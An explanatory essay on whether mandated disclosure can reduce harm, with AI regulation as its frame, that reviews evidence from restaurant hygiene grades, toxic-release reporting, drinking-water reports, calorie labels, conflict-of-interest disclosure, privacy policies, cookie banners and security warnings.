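# Can mandated disclosure work as an AI safety mechanism?

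## What mandated disclosure is and how it is meant to reduce harm

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires someone to give specified information to users, the public or a regulator, without requiring changes to the product. For instance, a manufacturer must print the fat content on a packet of cookies but doesn't have to change the recipe. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen such policies in *Full Disclosure*, from company accounts to the rollover ratings of cars. According to The American Prospect, they counted 133 that the US federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005. Lawmakers have since applied the method to artificial intelligence, requiring labels on synthetic images, notices that a chatbot is not a person, published accounts of how companies manage dangerous models, and reports of accidents.

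Other kinds of regulation constrain companies more directly. A ban takes a product off the market. A licensing rule makes a company wait for permission, which the authority can refuse. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterward. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct or claims against a standard. Under a pure disclosure duty, a company complies by publishing the required document on time, even if its contents are alarming. In practice these tools overlap. A law may require a company to publish the results of an audit, and the fear of lawsuits pushes companies to reveal risks that no statute requires them to disclose.

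Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure from standards and taxes by the signal a company receives. A safety inspector tells a factory manager whether the machine guards comply, and a pollution tax puts a price on the discharge. Under mandated disclosure, the company has to work out from the behavior of its customers, investors or employees whether anyone minds what it has revealed, and everyone, including the company, is free to do nothing in response.

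That freedom is a large part of disclosure's appeal. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) criticizes the method at length, but also explains why legislators like it. Disclosure costs the treasury almost nothing, appeals to believers in free markets and to believers in personal autonomy, and is more acceptable to companies than harsher rules. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung) gives the less cynical explanation that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes and subsidies prove impractical.

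### Three audiences

Much depends on who receives a disclosure. It may go to the person exposed to the risk, as when a law requires a chatbot's operator to tell users that they are not talking to a human. It may go to the public, which in practice mostly means intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, insurers and campaign groups. For example, California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish a safety framework (an account of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models), which hardly any chatbot users will read. Or it may go to a regulator, sometimes in confidence, as when the developer of a highly capable model reports a serious safety incident to a state agency.

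Statutes usually specify exactly who must disclose but are vague about who should read the disclosures. The US campaign finance law of 1971 named the electorate as its audience, and most of the laws that Fung and colleagues studied refer only to "the public." This vagueness lets new groups of readers use the information, but it also means that drafters may never ask whether any particular reader is able to use it.

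### The disclosure chain

Fung and colleagues describe the intended mechanism as an "action cycle." A company publishes information. Users take it in, revise their opinion of the product and act differently, perhaps by buying something else or putting political pressure on the company. The company notices, works out how the change affects its business, and alters the product or practice.

They also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective, using the example of nutrition labels on cookies. Shoppers may ignore the label, in which case it has no effect. Or they may switch to a cookie with less sugar but more saturated fat, or to a lower-fat cookie but eat so many more that the benefit disappears. In those cases, the label changes what shoppers eat but does not reduce heart disease. It is effective only if their diets improve overall.

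One can rewrite the cycle as a list of conditions, the disclosure chain, all of which must hold before disclosure reduces harm:

1. The duty covers the case. US nutrition labeling originally exempted restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets.
2. The discloser complies, and truthfully. For years the US Department of Labor checked only a small percentage of the financial reports that unions had to file, and many came in late or incomplete.
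3. The recipient notices the information. People pay less attention to a notice the more often they meet it, a decline known as label fatigue.
4. The recipient understands it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of the Miranda warning, the statement of rights that American police must give to suspects before questioning them in custody. Detainees paraphrased each part directly after hearing it, and only 38.5 percent showed good comprehension even of the easiest wording.
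5. The recipient can act on it. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 left millions of people unsure what they should do when the color changed.
6. The action reduces the harm, which is where the cookies can go wrong.

Losses along the chain multiply, so their combined effect is easy to underestimate. The example below assumes a law that requires visible labels on synthetic videos, and starts with 1,000 occasions on which such a video would otherwise trick a viewer into a damaging decision. The percentages are invented, and each applies to the occasions remaining from the line above.

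| Condition | Share that survives (invented) | Occasions left |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the video | 80% | 800 |
| Someone attaches a truthful label | 70% | 560 |
| The viewer notices the label | 60% | 336 |
| The viewer understands it | 70% | 235 |
| The viewer can act on it and does | 50% | 118 |
| The action prevents the harm | 60% | 71 |

The law prevents only about 7 percent of the harm, even though each condition holds at least half of the time. If every viewer noticed the label, the figure would rise only to about 12 percent. If all six conditions each held 90 percent of the time, the law would still fail in nearly half of cases, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53.

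The calculation probably overstates how much harm the law prevents, because it treats all the occasions as equally bad. People who set out to deceive are the least likely to attach a truthful label, so their videos are overrepresented among the 240 that drop out for lack of one. If their videos do most of the damage, the law prevents much less than 7 percent of it. The table also leaves out harm that labels might cause elsewhere, such as the implied truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe whatever carries no label.

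### Why companies might not disclose without a law

There is a serious economic argument, known as unraveling, that much of this law should be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of the subject (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), summarizes the argument: a sophisticated buyer knows that the seller could reveal more and so assumes the worst about anything left out, which forces the seller to reveal everything.

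Suppose five sellers have products with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay in proportion to the safety they expect. If no seller publishes its score, buyers expect the average, 3. The sellers at 4 and 5 would earn more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that any silent seller is at 1, 2 or 3, and they expect 2, so the seller at 3 publishes too. The two remaining sellers average 1.5, so the seller at 2 also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the only silent seller has a score of 1.

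Small changes to the assumptions stop the process. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.6 points, the seller at 2 nets 1.4 by publishing and 1.5 by keeping quiet. It therefore keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell the two least safe products apart. If buyers instead draw no conclusion from silence and go on expecting 3, the sellers at 1 and 2, which a safety regulator would most like to hear from, never have a reason to publish.

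*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of how much people infer from silence. In a simple game, a sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback on how their guesses turned out. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. Feedback matters because someone who buys from the same shop every week may learn what it means when the shop leaves something out, but few people choose a surgeon or a mortgage often enough to learn this.

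The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes don't show a film to critics before release because they are confident that the reviews will be bad. Audiences should infer that these films are bad, but according to research that Loewenstein and colleagues review, they initially do better than films that critics saw and mostly disliked. Makers of fattier salad dressings likewise chose not to put nutrition labels on them until US law required it, and sales of those dressings then fell. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count nutrition labeling among the relative successes but doubt that the law deserves the credit, since American tastes may already have been moving toward low-fat food.

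A legal duty is therefore useful for getting bad news disclosed. The skeptics' strongest arguments concern a separate question, which is what people do with that news once they have it.

### The case against

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar (Chicago) and Carl Schneider (Michigan) expanded their 2010 article into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. In their summary of the book, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they write that "disclosure does not work; it cannot be fixed." They draw on a survey of other people's empirical studies across many fields. They also argue that failure is built into the technique, because success requires lawmakers, disclosers and recipients all to do a long series of unlikely things, much as in the chain above.

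They argue that people cannot absorb long, technical documents, which they call the overload problem. The usual remedy is to simplify the documents. Their more original point is that simplification cannot solve the accumulation problem, which is that people receive too many disclosures. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a much better mortgage form, which scored well in experiments. But that form is one of at least 50 that a borrower receives at the closing of the loan, in a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages. Each lawmaker who requires a disclosure draws on the same limited public attention, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total.

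They also doubt that people want to make the decisions that disclosure leaves to them. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on their wish for medical information but only 33 on their wish to make the medical decision themselves. People who know their options also may not use them. Estimates suggest that 78 to 96 percent of American suspects waive their Miranda rights.

This is strong evidence about cases where a novice faces an expert and has to make a complicated choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider define the disclosure they criticize in those terms, as standard information that a lawmaker thinks the recipient needs to choose wisely. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the business ethicist Eric Orts accuses them of stretching their conclusion well beyond such cases. He points to securities regulation and greenhouse gas reporting, where having to produce a number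 may prompt a review inside the firm, however consumers respond. Orts offers these as plausible successes but gives no measurements, so they are weak evidence that disclosure works, though they are a reason to look for its effects on the company rather than on the customer.

### Disclosure that works without ordinary readers

Loewenstein and colleagues find that disclosers often change their behavior even though the recipients of the disclosure barely react. They call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. In 2009 an announcement named the eight US physicians who earned the most from industry as speakers and listed the amounts. Their payments dropped significantly the following year compared with those of the next eight, who had not been named. Similarly, there is fairly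 weak evidence that shoppers respond to energy labels on appliances and much stronger evidence that manufacturers do. In the European Union so many appliances reached the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++.

The reviewers suspect that companies respond to information their customers ignore because they overestimate how closely the public is watching, or because they feel guilty. They admit that the first effect might wear off once companies discover how few people look. Disclosure can also backfire. In a series of experiments on advice, advisers with a conflict of interest did better, and the people they advised did worse, when the advisers disclosed the conflict. The advisers apparently felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Publishing executive salaries may also have pushed them up, because company boards want to pay above the median.

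Disclosure can also work through intermediaries, who use information that consumers overlook. The US rule requiring employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals in the workplace seems to influence employers more than workers, and to have more effect where a union can interpret the information and act on it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to this kind of argument that consumer watchdogs can get the information they need without a mandate, and often rely on their own product tests.

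That argument is convincing for a toaster, which a magazine can buy and take apart, but much less so for facts that exist only inside the company. Until US banks had to publish the demographics of their mortgage lending, neighborhoods that suffered discrimination had no figures to fight it with. Some factories, as Fung and colleagues point out, had never added up their toxic emissions before the law made them report the total, so a watchdog had nothing to obtain. An AI developer's internal safety tests and near misses are more like the emissions than the toaster, because outsiders can test a finished model but cannot reconstruct what its developer saw during training.

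A competent intermediary notices and understands disclosures on behalf of the people they are meant for. If disclosures were always noticed and understood in the invented example, the share of harm prevented would rise from 7 to about 17 percent. The other conditions would still fail as often as before, and the intermediary needs a way to make the discloser care, such as a readership, an insurance policy it can cancel or the power to fine.

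### What it means for disclosure to carry weight

A disclosure duty should be judged by whether disclosure itself noticeably reduces a risk, even if nobody adds another safeguard. The reduction counts however it happens, whether users heed a warning, a newspaper criticizes the company, or the company changes its behavior out of embarrassment.

A 2009 US credit card law shows why the test needs care. It required card companies to show customers every month how much interest they would save by paying off the balance within 36 months. A study of 150 million accounts, reported by Loewenstein and colleagues, attributed only $74 million a year in savings to this notice, or about $24 for each of the roughly 3 million borrowers who changed their behavior. The same study attributed $20.8 billion a year in savings to a wider set of the law's provisions, only some of which were disclosure rules. Because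 the study did not separate these provisions, we can't tell how much of the larger sum came from disclosure.

A disclosure duty that fails the test can still be worth having in a supporting role. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, an analysis for the US advocacy group EPIC, sees two limited uses for disclosures on synthetic content, which are to put viewers on notice and to create evidence. A person defamed by a fake video can use the disclosure to prove to a judge that AI generated or altered it, and a copyright holder can use one to trace an infringing image to its creator. This evidence can help even if no viewer noticed the disclosure, but only because defamation and copyright law exist and courts enforce them. Loewenstein and his coauthors, who describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, warn that policymakers tend to adopt it because it meets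 the least resistance, in place of rules that would often do more.

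## Restaurant grades, pollution reports and calorie counts

The best evidence on mandated disclosure comes from fields where it has existed for decades. Its advocates most often cite the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1998. Loewenstein and colleagues called them "a paradigm for successful disclosure," and Fung and colleagues treated them as a model of simple information provided when people make a choice. The most striking finding about the grades, a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, has not held up, though the findings about restaurants and their customers have fared better.

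### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants had not had to show customers the results. Now restaurants received a card for the window after each inspection: an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the numerical score for anything lower. Inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches, and two for a working but dirty toilet.

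This was an unusually good opportunity to study disclosure, because inspections continued and the main change was who saw the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with confidential tax data on each restaurant's quarterly revenue. Their main sample had 13,544 restaurants. They could also compare compulsory with optional display, because inspectors issued cards throughout the county but each of its 88 incorporated cities decided whether and when to make restaurants post them.

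The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years. Most of the rise came from changes in scoring. The county dropped a subjective part of the score in July 1997, which added about 8 points, and changed the criteria again in March 1998, which added 2.3. Jin and Leslie attribute an increase of 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, to compulsory grade cards.

Customers clearly noticed the grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

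Scores still rose by 3.25 points where display was optional. Jin and Leslie warn against interpreting this as unraveling, because restaurants may have been preparing for the day their city made the cards compulsory. Customers also did not seem to penalize restaurants for not displaying a card. In the optional cities, revenue did not differ significantly between restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no card. Jin and Leslie suspect that people assumed restaurants without a card had not been inspected yet.

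The cards also affected the inspectors. Without cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Once a card depended on the score, a large spike appeared at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short is a much more plausible explanation than restaurants aiming precisely for 90. So some of the rise in scores was probably due to leniency, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much cleaner the kitchens became.

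### The dispute over hospital admissions

Jin and Leslie turned to hospital records because lenient marking would not prevent food poisoning. In 1998 admissions for foodborne digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders in the county rose by 2.9 percent. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

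Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. Officials or commentators cited its illness finding in 61 percent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The three researchers had believed the finding themselves. They were planning a randomized trial of grading in Seattle and King County, with hospital admissions as a main outcome, when they realized that admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. They then reexamined the Los Angeles result to find out why an effect had been detectable there.

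Jin and Leslie had hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983 through 2009 and added reports of salmonella cases going back to 1964. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years just before 1995. The main source was apparently a single large egg ranch. Northern California escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state partly measured the end of the outbreak.

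Reported salmonella cases fell about as much in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Between 1994 and 1999, cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County. In 1998, when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards, the rate fell by about 20 percent there and 41 percent in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades that year, and found an effect of the same size.

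Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the original model, which compares foodborne with other digestive illnesses, in Los Angeles and elsewhere, before and after 1998. The model assumes that the two kinds of illness follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, however, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in natural logarithms (about 17 percent), while other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. The changes in Los Angeles were almost the same, a fall of 0.19 and a rise of 0.08. But the original model averages the two trends outside Los Angeles into a single fall of 0.05. Compared with that average, Los Angeles appears to have had an exceptional fall in foodborne illness and an exceptional rise in other digestive illnesses, so the model produces a large estimated benefit from grading, 0.28. When Ho and colleagues let the trends differ, the estimate is 0.02 in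 the other direction.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion but conceded that the decline in foodborne illness is insignificant in a comparison of Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading may have spilled over into neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that any spillover should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors needed months to issue cards to more than 20,000 restaurants. But the apparent effect shows up across ten counties within the first quarter of 1998. They also quoted Jin and Leslie as accepting that the corrected model's results are "more trustworthy."

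The critics have the stronger case, but their result does not prove that grading had no effect on health. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these hospital admissions a year, and the corrected estimates have a standard error of about 0.10, so a real reduction of 10 percent could easily go undetected. Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. But the hospital data were much of the evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, so losing them also weakens the case that the scores reflected cleaner kitchens.

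Later work elsewhere is more encouraging, if not decisive. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after New York City introduced letter grades, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. The study counted infections, which are much more common than hospital admissions, but because it compared one city with the rest of the state, the kind of local shock that misled researchers in Los Angeles could have distorted the result. In San Francisco, the experiment in *Digitizing Disclosure* put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions fell by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to others, and by a further 9 percent when Yelp showed an alert on the worst. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one.

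In 2005, Simon, Leslie and colleagues published a version of the hospital analysis that attributed a 13.1 percent decrease in admissions to grading. Ho and colleagues found the same flaws in it, but CityHealth still cites the figure in *A, B, or C?*, a page urging local policymakers to adopt grading.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a harder test of disclosure because plants measure their own releases and few of the people affected are their customers. A 1986 law requires manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees to report how much of each listed chemical they release, if they make or use more than a threshold amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The first figures, published in 1989, covered 22,000 facilities and around 6 billion pounds of toxic substances, according to Beierle's *Environmental Information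 Disclosure*.

Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the program one of the nation's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. The fall is impressive because the law did not require anyone to emit less. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) asked how much of the fall the disclosure caused.

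Nobody can measure directly whether the EPA's disclosure program reduced toxic emissions, because nobody tracked them before it began. There is no earlier trend to compare with, and, as *Regulating Pollution through Information Disclosure* points out, no data on plants that did not have to report. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that people reacted to the figures in ways that gave companies a reason to clean up. Several studies in the 1990s found that the share prices of heavy polluters dropped abnormally around the days the EPA released the data. One of them, on the chemical industry, concluded that investors reacted only once repeated releases let them compare a company's performance over time.

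Bui noticed a flaw in these studies. They treat each company's share price as a separate piece of evidence, which makes sense if companies announce their news on different days, but the EPA publishes everyone's data on the same day. If oil shares happen to fall that day for an unrelated reason, the studies count thirty oil companies as thirty separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction for petroleum companies, and the shares of companies that reported were hard to tell apart from those of companies that did not. The correction has been applied only to this one industry, but the flaw affects the earlier studies generally. Neighbors do not seem to have reacted much either. Bui and a coauthor had previously found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts.

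Petroleum refineries became substantially cleaner without switching to unlisted chemicals or changing what they produced. But their toxic emissions tracked their emissions of ordinary air pollutants, such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides, which the government regulates conventionally. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling those other pollutants, and were lower relative to output in states that had set their own targets for toxic reductions. Bui concludes that conventional regulation accounts for much of the reduction, and that disclosure most probably worked by giving state and local governments data they used to write stricter rules. If so, the inventory was valuable mainly as an input to other regulation.

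The reported fall may also overstate the real one. Plants supply their own figures, and Bui describes data "riddled with errors," including company totals smaller than the sum of their parts. Quality checks covered only about 50 plants. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported drops in air emissions did not always match similar drops in the readings. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws, also points out that pounds of chemicals reveal little about toxicity or exposure. A plant can cut its total by eliminating a large amount of a fairly mild substance while still releasing a small amount of a very dangerous one.

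### Drinking-water reports

There is firmer evidence that disclosure changed how American water utilities behaved. Since 1999 they have had to produce an annual water quality report for customers, listing any violations of federal standards in the previous calendar year. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to every customer, while the smallest need only provide it on request.

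*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, the large systems broke a standard about once every two years on average. Having to mail the reports cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. It also cut their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent, according to the same researchers' *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*.

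In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) repeated the analysis for 46,900 systems across the country. They matched each system above a size threshold with a similar one below it and compared how violations changed after 1998. Systems that had to publish a report, rather than just supply it on request, had about 33 percent fewer health-based violations, a fall from roughly 119 to 80 a year per thousand systems. The effect held steady through 2001, the last year of the data, although Fung and colleagues had predicted that it would fade. Mailing the report rather than printing it in a local newspaper had no consistent additional effect.

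The result disappears in one version of the analysis that leaves out systems with more than 10,000 customers, so larger utilities may account for much of it. Utilities also test their own water, and earlier research by Bennear and others found that some sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records are on paper. They did test whether utilities were avoiding alarming bacterial violations by using extra disinfectant, which kills microbes but adds to a less noticeable risk by creating byproducts that may cause cancer. They found no sign of this, although byproduct violations were so rare that the test was weak.

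It is puzzling that the reports worked, since households cannot switch water companies. They can buy bottled water, but drinking accounts for so little of their tap water use that the utility would hardly notice. Bennear and Olmstead originally thought that utilities feared a political response. They doubted that utilities were learning anything from preparing the reports, since utilities already had to report violations to the state. They changed their minds after studying the national data. If angry residents were behind the effect, one might expect it to vary with customers' income, race, education or politics, but it did not do so consistently. Bennear and Olmstead now think that preparing the reports probably led utilities to improve how they operate.

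The researchers inferred this by elimination, because they did not observe what any utility did differently. The telltale heart effect would also produce much the same response everywhere. In either case, the reports had an effect without customers having to do anything. But enforceable limits on contaminants already existed, and the improvement was that utilities obeyed them more often.

### Calorie labels and conflicts of interest

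Calorie labels depend much more on the reader. Since 2018, US law has required restaurant chains with at least 20 outlets to print calorie counts on their menus. Customers see the number when ordering and can easily choose another dish, so several links in the disclosure chain should be strong.

Calorie labels have a real but very small effect on food choices. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke et al., 2025), a Cochrane review that systematically surveys the medical evidence, included 25 studies. It found that labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8 percent on average, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The evidence on what people actually ate was less certain. A reduction this small may matter a little across a whole population over many years, but it will not noticeably change most individual diets. The average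 also leaves out any changes restaurants make to their recipes after they start displaying calorie counts.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment in which disclosing a conflict of interest backfired. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In half of the cases where the adviser gained from a high estimate, the participant was told how the adviser was paid.

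Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Disclosure made estimators more suspicious, and they marked the suggestion down by about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't make up for the extra $4, so their estimates ended up higher. From the disclosure, they could tell which way the advice was likely to be wrong, but not by how much. This was a game with small stakes between strangers, and a financial adviser who depends on repeat business might behave differently. Still, the result shows a risk specific to disclosures about people who can adjust their behavior afterward. Restaurant grades don't carry the same risk, because a restaurant can't expect to gain by responding to its grade with a dirtier kitchen.

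### What separates the stronger results from the weaker

| Mandate | Who produces the information | What the recipient can easily do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Government inspectors | Eat elsewhere | Scores up 5 percent and more revenue for A restaurants; no reliable evidence of less illness |
| Toxics Release Inventory | The plant | Very little | Reported releases down over 45 percent, by an unknown amount because of disclosure |
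| Water reports | The utility, under federal testing rules | Buy bottled water | About a third fewer health-based violations |
| Calorie labels | The restaurant | Order another dish | 1.8 percent fewer calories selected |
| Conflict-of-interest statements | The adviser | Discount the advice, without knowing by how much | More biased advice |

Four features could explain why disclosure works: a simple measure, an independent party that produces it, an easy alternative for the recipient, and a discloser who fears the result. Restaurant grades have all four, but the other cases suggest that the features are not equally important. Calorie counts are simple and the alternative is on the same menu, yet they barely change what people order. Water violations fell by a third even though customers have almost no alternative and their reports are fairly technical.

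Restaurants and water utilities both have a reason to dislike a bad result. A B is visibly worse than an A, and a water violation is a breach of the law that the utility must admit to its own customers. A calorie count has no pass mark, so a restaurant that sells a 1,200-calorie burger hasn't failed at anything, and some of its customers want a burger that big. Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest have even less to fear, because the disclosure shows how they are paid but not how good their advice is. Five cases from such different fields can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against judging a mandate mainly by how readable the disclosures are.

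A clear standard also has a drawback, because disclosers work toward whatever it measures. The spike at 90 points in Los Angeles is a mild example. Report cards on heart surgery are a more serious one. Ho and colleagues cite research concluding that they left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. In a 2005 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie said that health insurers would chase the best grade even if its criteria were poor, and that a single grade would mean little anyway because one customer wants the cheapest plan and another the best care at any price. Restaurant grades have less of this second problem because people broadly agree about what a clean kitchen is.

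Independent measurement also costs far more than printing a grade card. Los Angeles needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. New York City budgeted $3.2 million to introduce its grades, which raised its food safety program's spending by roughly 19 percent. Disclosure looked cheap in Los Angeles because the county already employed the inspectors. A legislature that wants equally reliable information about AI systems has to pay someone to produce it or accept the companies' own figures, as the EPA did with toxic releases.

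## Privacy notices, cookie banners and security warnings

An American household receives a water quality report once a year, but people see notices on websites and apps every day. Privacy policies, cookie banners and browser warnings have existed long enough for researchers to measure how people respond to such frequent disclosure.

### Policies that almost nobody reads

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how long an American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of every site they visited in a year. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, or about ten minutes of reading. At an estimated 1,462 different sites a year, that comes to 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, compared with the roughly 72 minutes a day people then spent online.

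The number of sites is the least certain part of the calculation, because McDonald and Cranor had to scale it up from weekly and monthly figures. Their range of 181 to 304 hours mostly reflects differences in policy length, so it understates this uncertainty. But even a quarter as many sites would mean 61 hours of reading a year, more than twice what the average taxpayer spent on a federal income tax return. Their better-known estimate, that this reading would cost the country $781 billion a year, is less robust because it values an hour at work at eight times an hour at home, and working time accounts for $617 billion of the total.

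In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested whether people read privacy policies and terms of service by inviting 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74 percent used a quick-join option that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though reading them should have taken at least 15 minutes. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent of participants missed these clauses, and 93 percent agreed to the terms.

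The students lost nothing by missing the clause about the child, because no court would enforce it. But they also missed the clause about employers, which is the kind of term a real company might include.

An unread policy can still be useful to a regulator. McDonald and Cranor explain that American companies did not generally have to publish a privacy policy, but if a company published one, the Federal Trade Commission could take action against the company for breaking it.

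### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers can use cookies to track people from site to site. Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get visitors' informed consent before storing cookies that are not strictly necessary. This requirement goes further than disclosure alone, because a site has to respect a refusal. It also gives visitors something easy to do, which privacy policies do not.

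Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie banner on a German shopping website and recorded how 82,890 visitors responded. About 37 percent of visitors interacted with a banner in the bottom left corner, where it covered the text they were reading, but only 3 percent interacted with a bar at the top. Adding a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

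Default settings mattered even more. Around 30 percent of mobile visitors and 10 percent of desktop visitors accepted all cookies when the boxes for each type were already ticked, but fewer than 0.1 percent did when the boxes were empty. The pattern was similar in records from a company that supplies banners to 2,000 other websites. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 99 percent accepted all cookies if the boxes were ticked in advance and 6 percent if they were not. Preferences about tracking can't differ that much between two groups of similar visitors, so most of these clicks are poor evidence of what people wanted.

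A follow-up survey suggests why, although only 110 people answered it, so the proportions are rough. Of 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, 13 out of habit, and 11 to protect their privacy (they could give several reasons). In response to another question, 28 of 94 wrongly expected to lose access to the site if they declined cookies.

Websites also often broke the rules. Utz and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 popular sites in which 92 percent stored at least one cookie that could identify a visitor before showing any notice. On those sites, even a visitor who read the banner carefully and refused was too late to prevent all the tracking.

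### How repetition dulls attention

Label fatigue is partly annoyance, but the underlying process is what psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. After someone sees a warning, the brain keeps a mental model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen, without deciding to ignore the warning. When the person stops seeing the warning for a while, the model fades and attention partly recovers.

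To observe how people get used to warnings, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements while they looked at 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and half changed their color, symbol or animation. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas declined with repetition. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, had already reported a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure.

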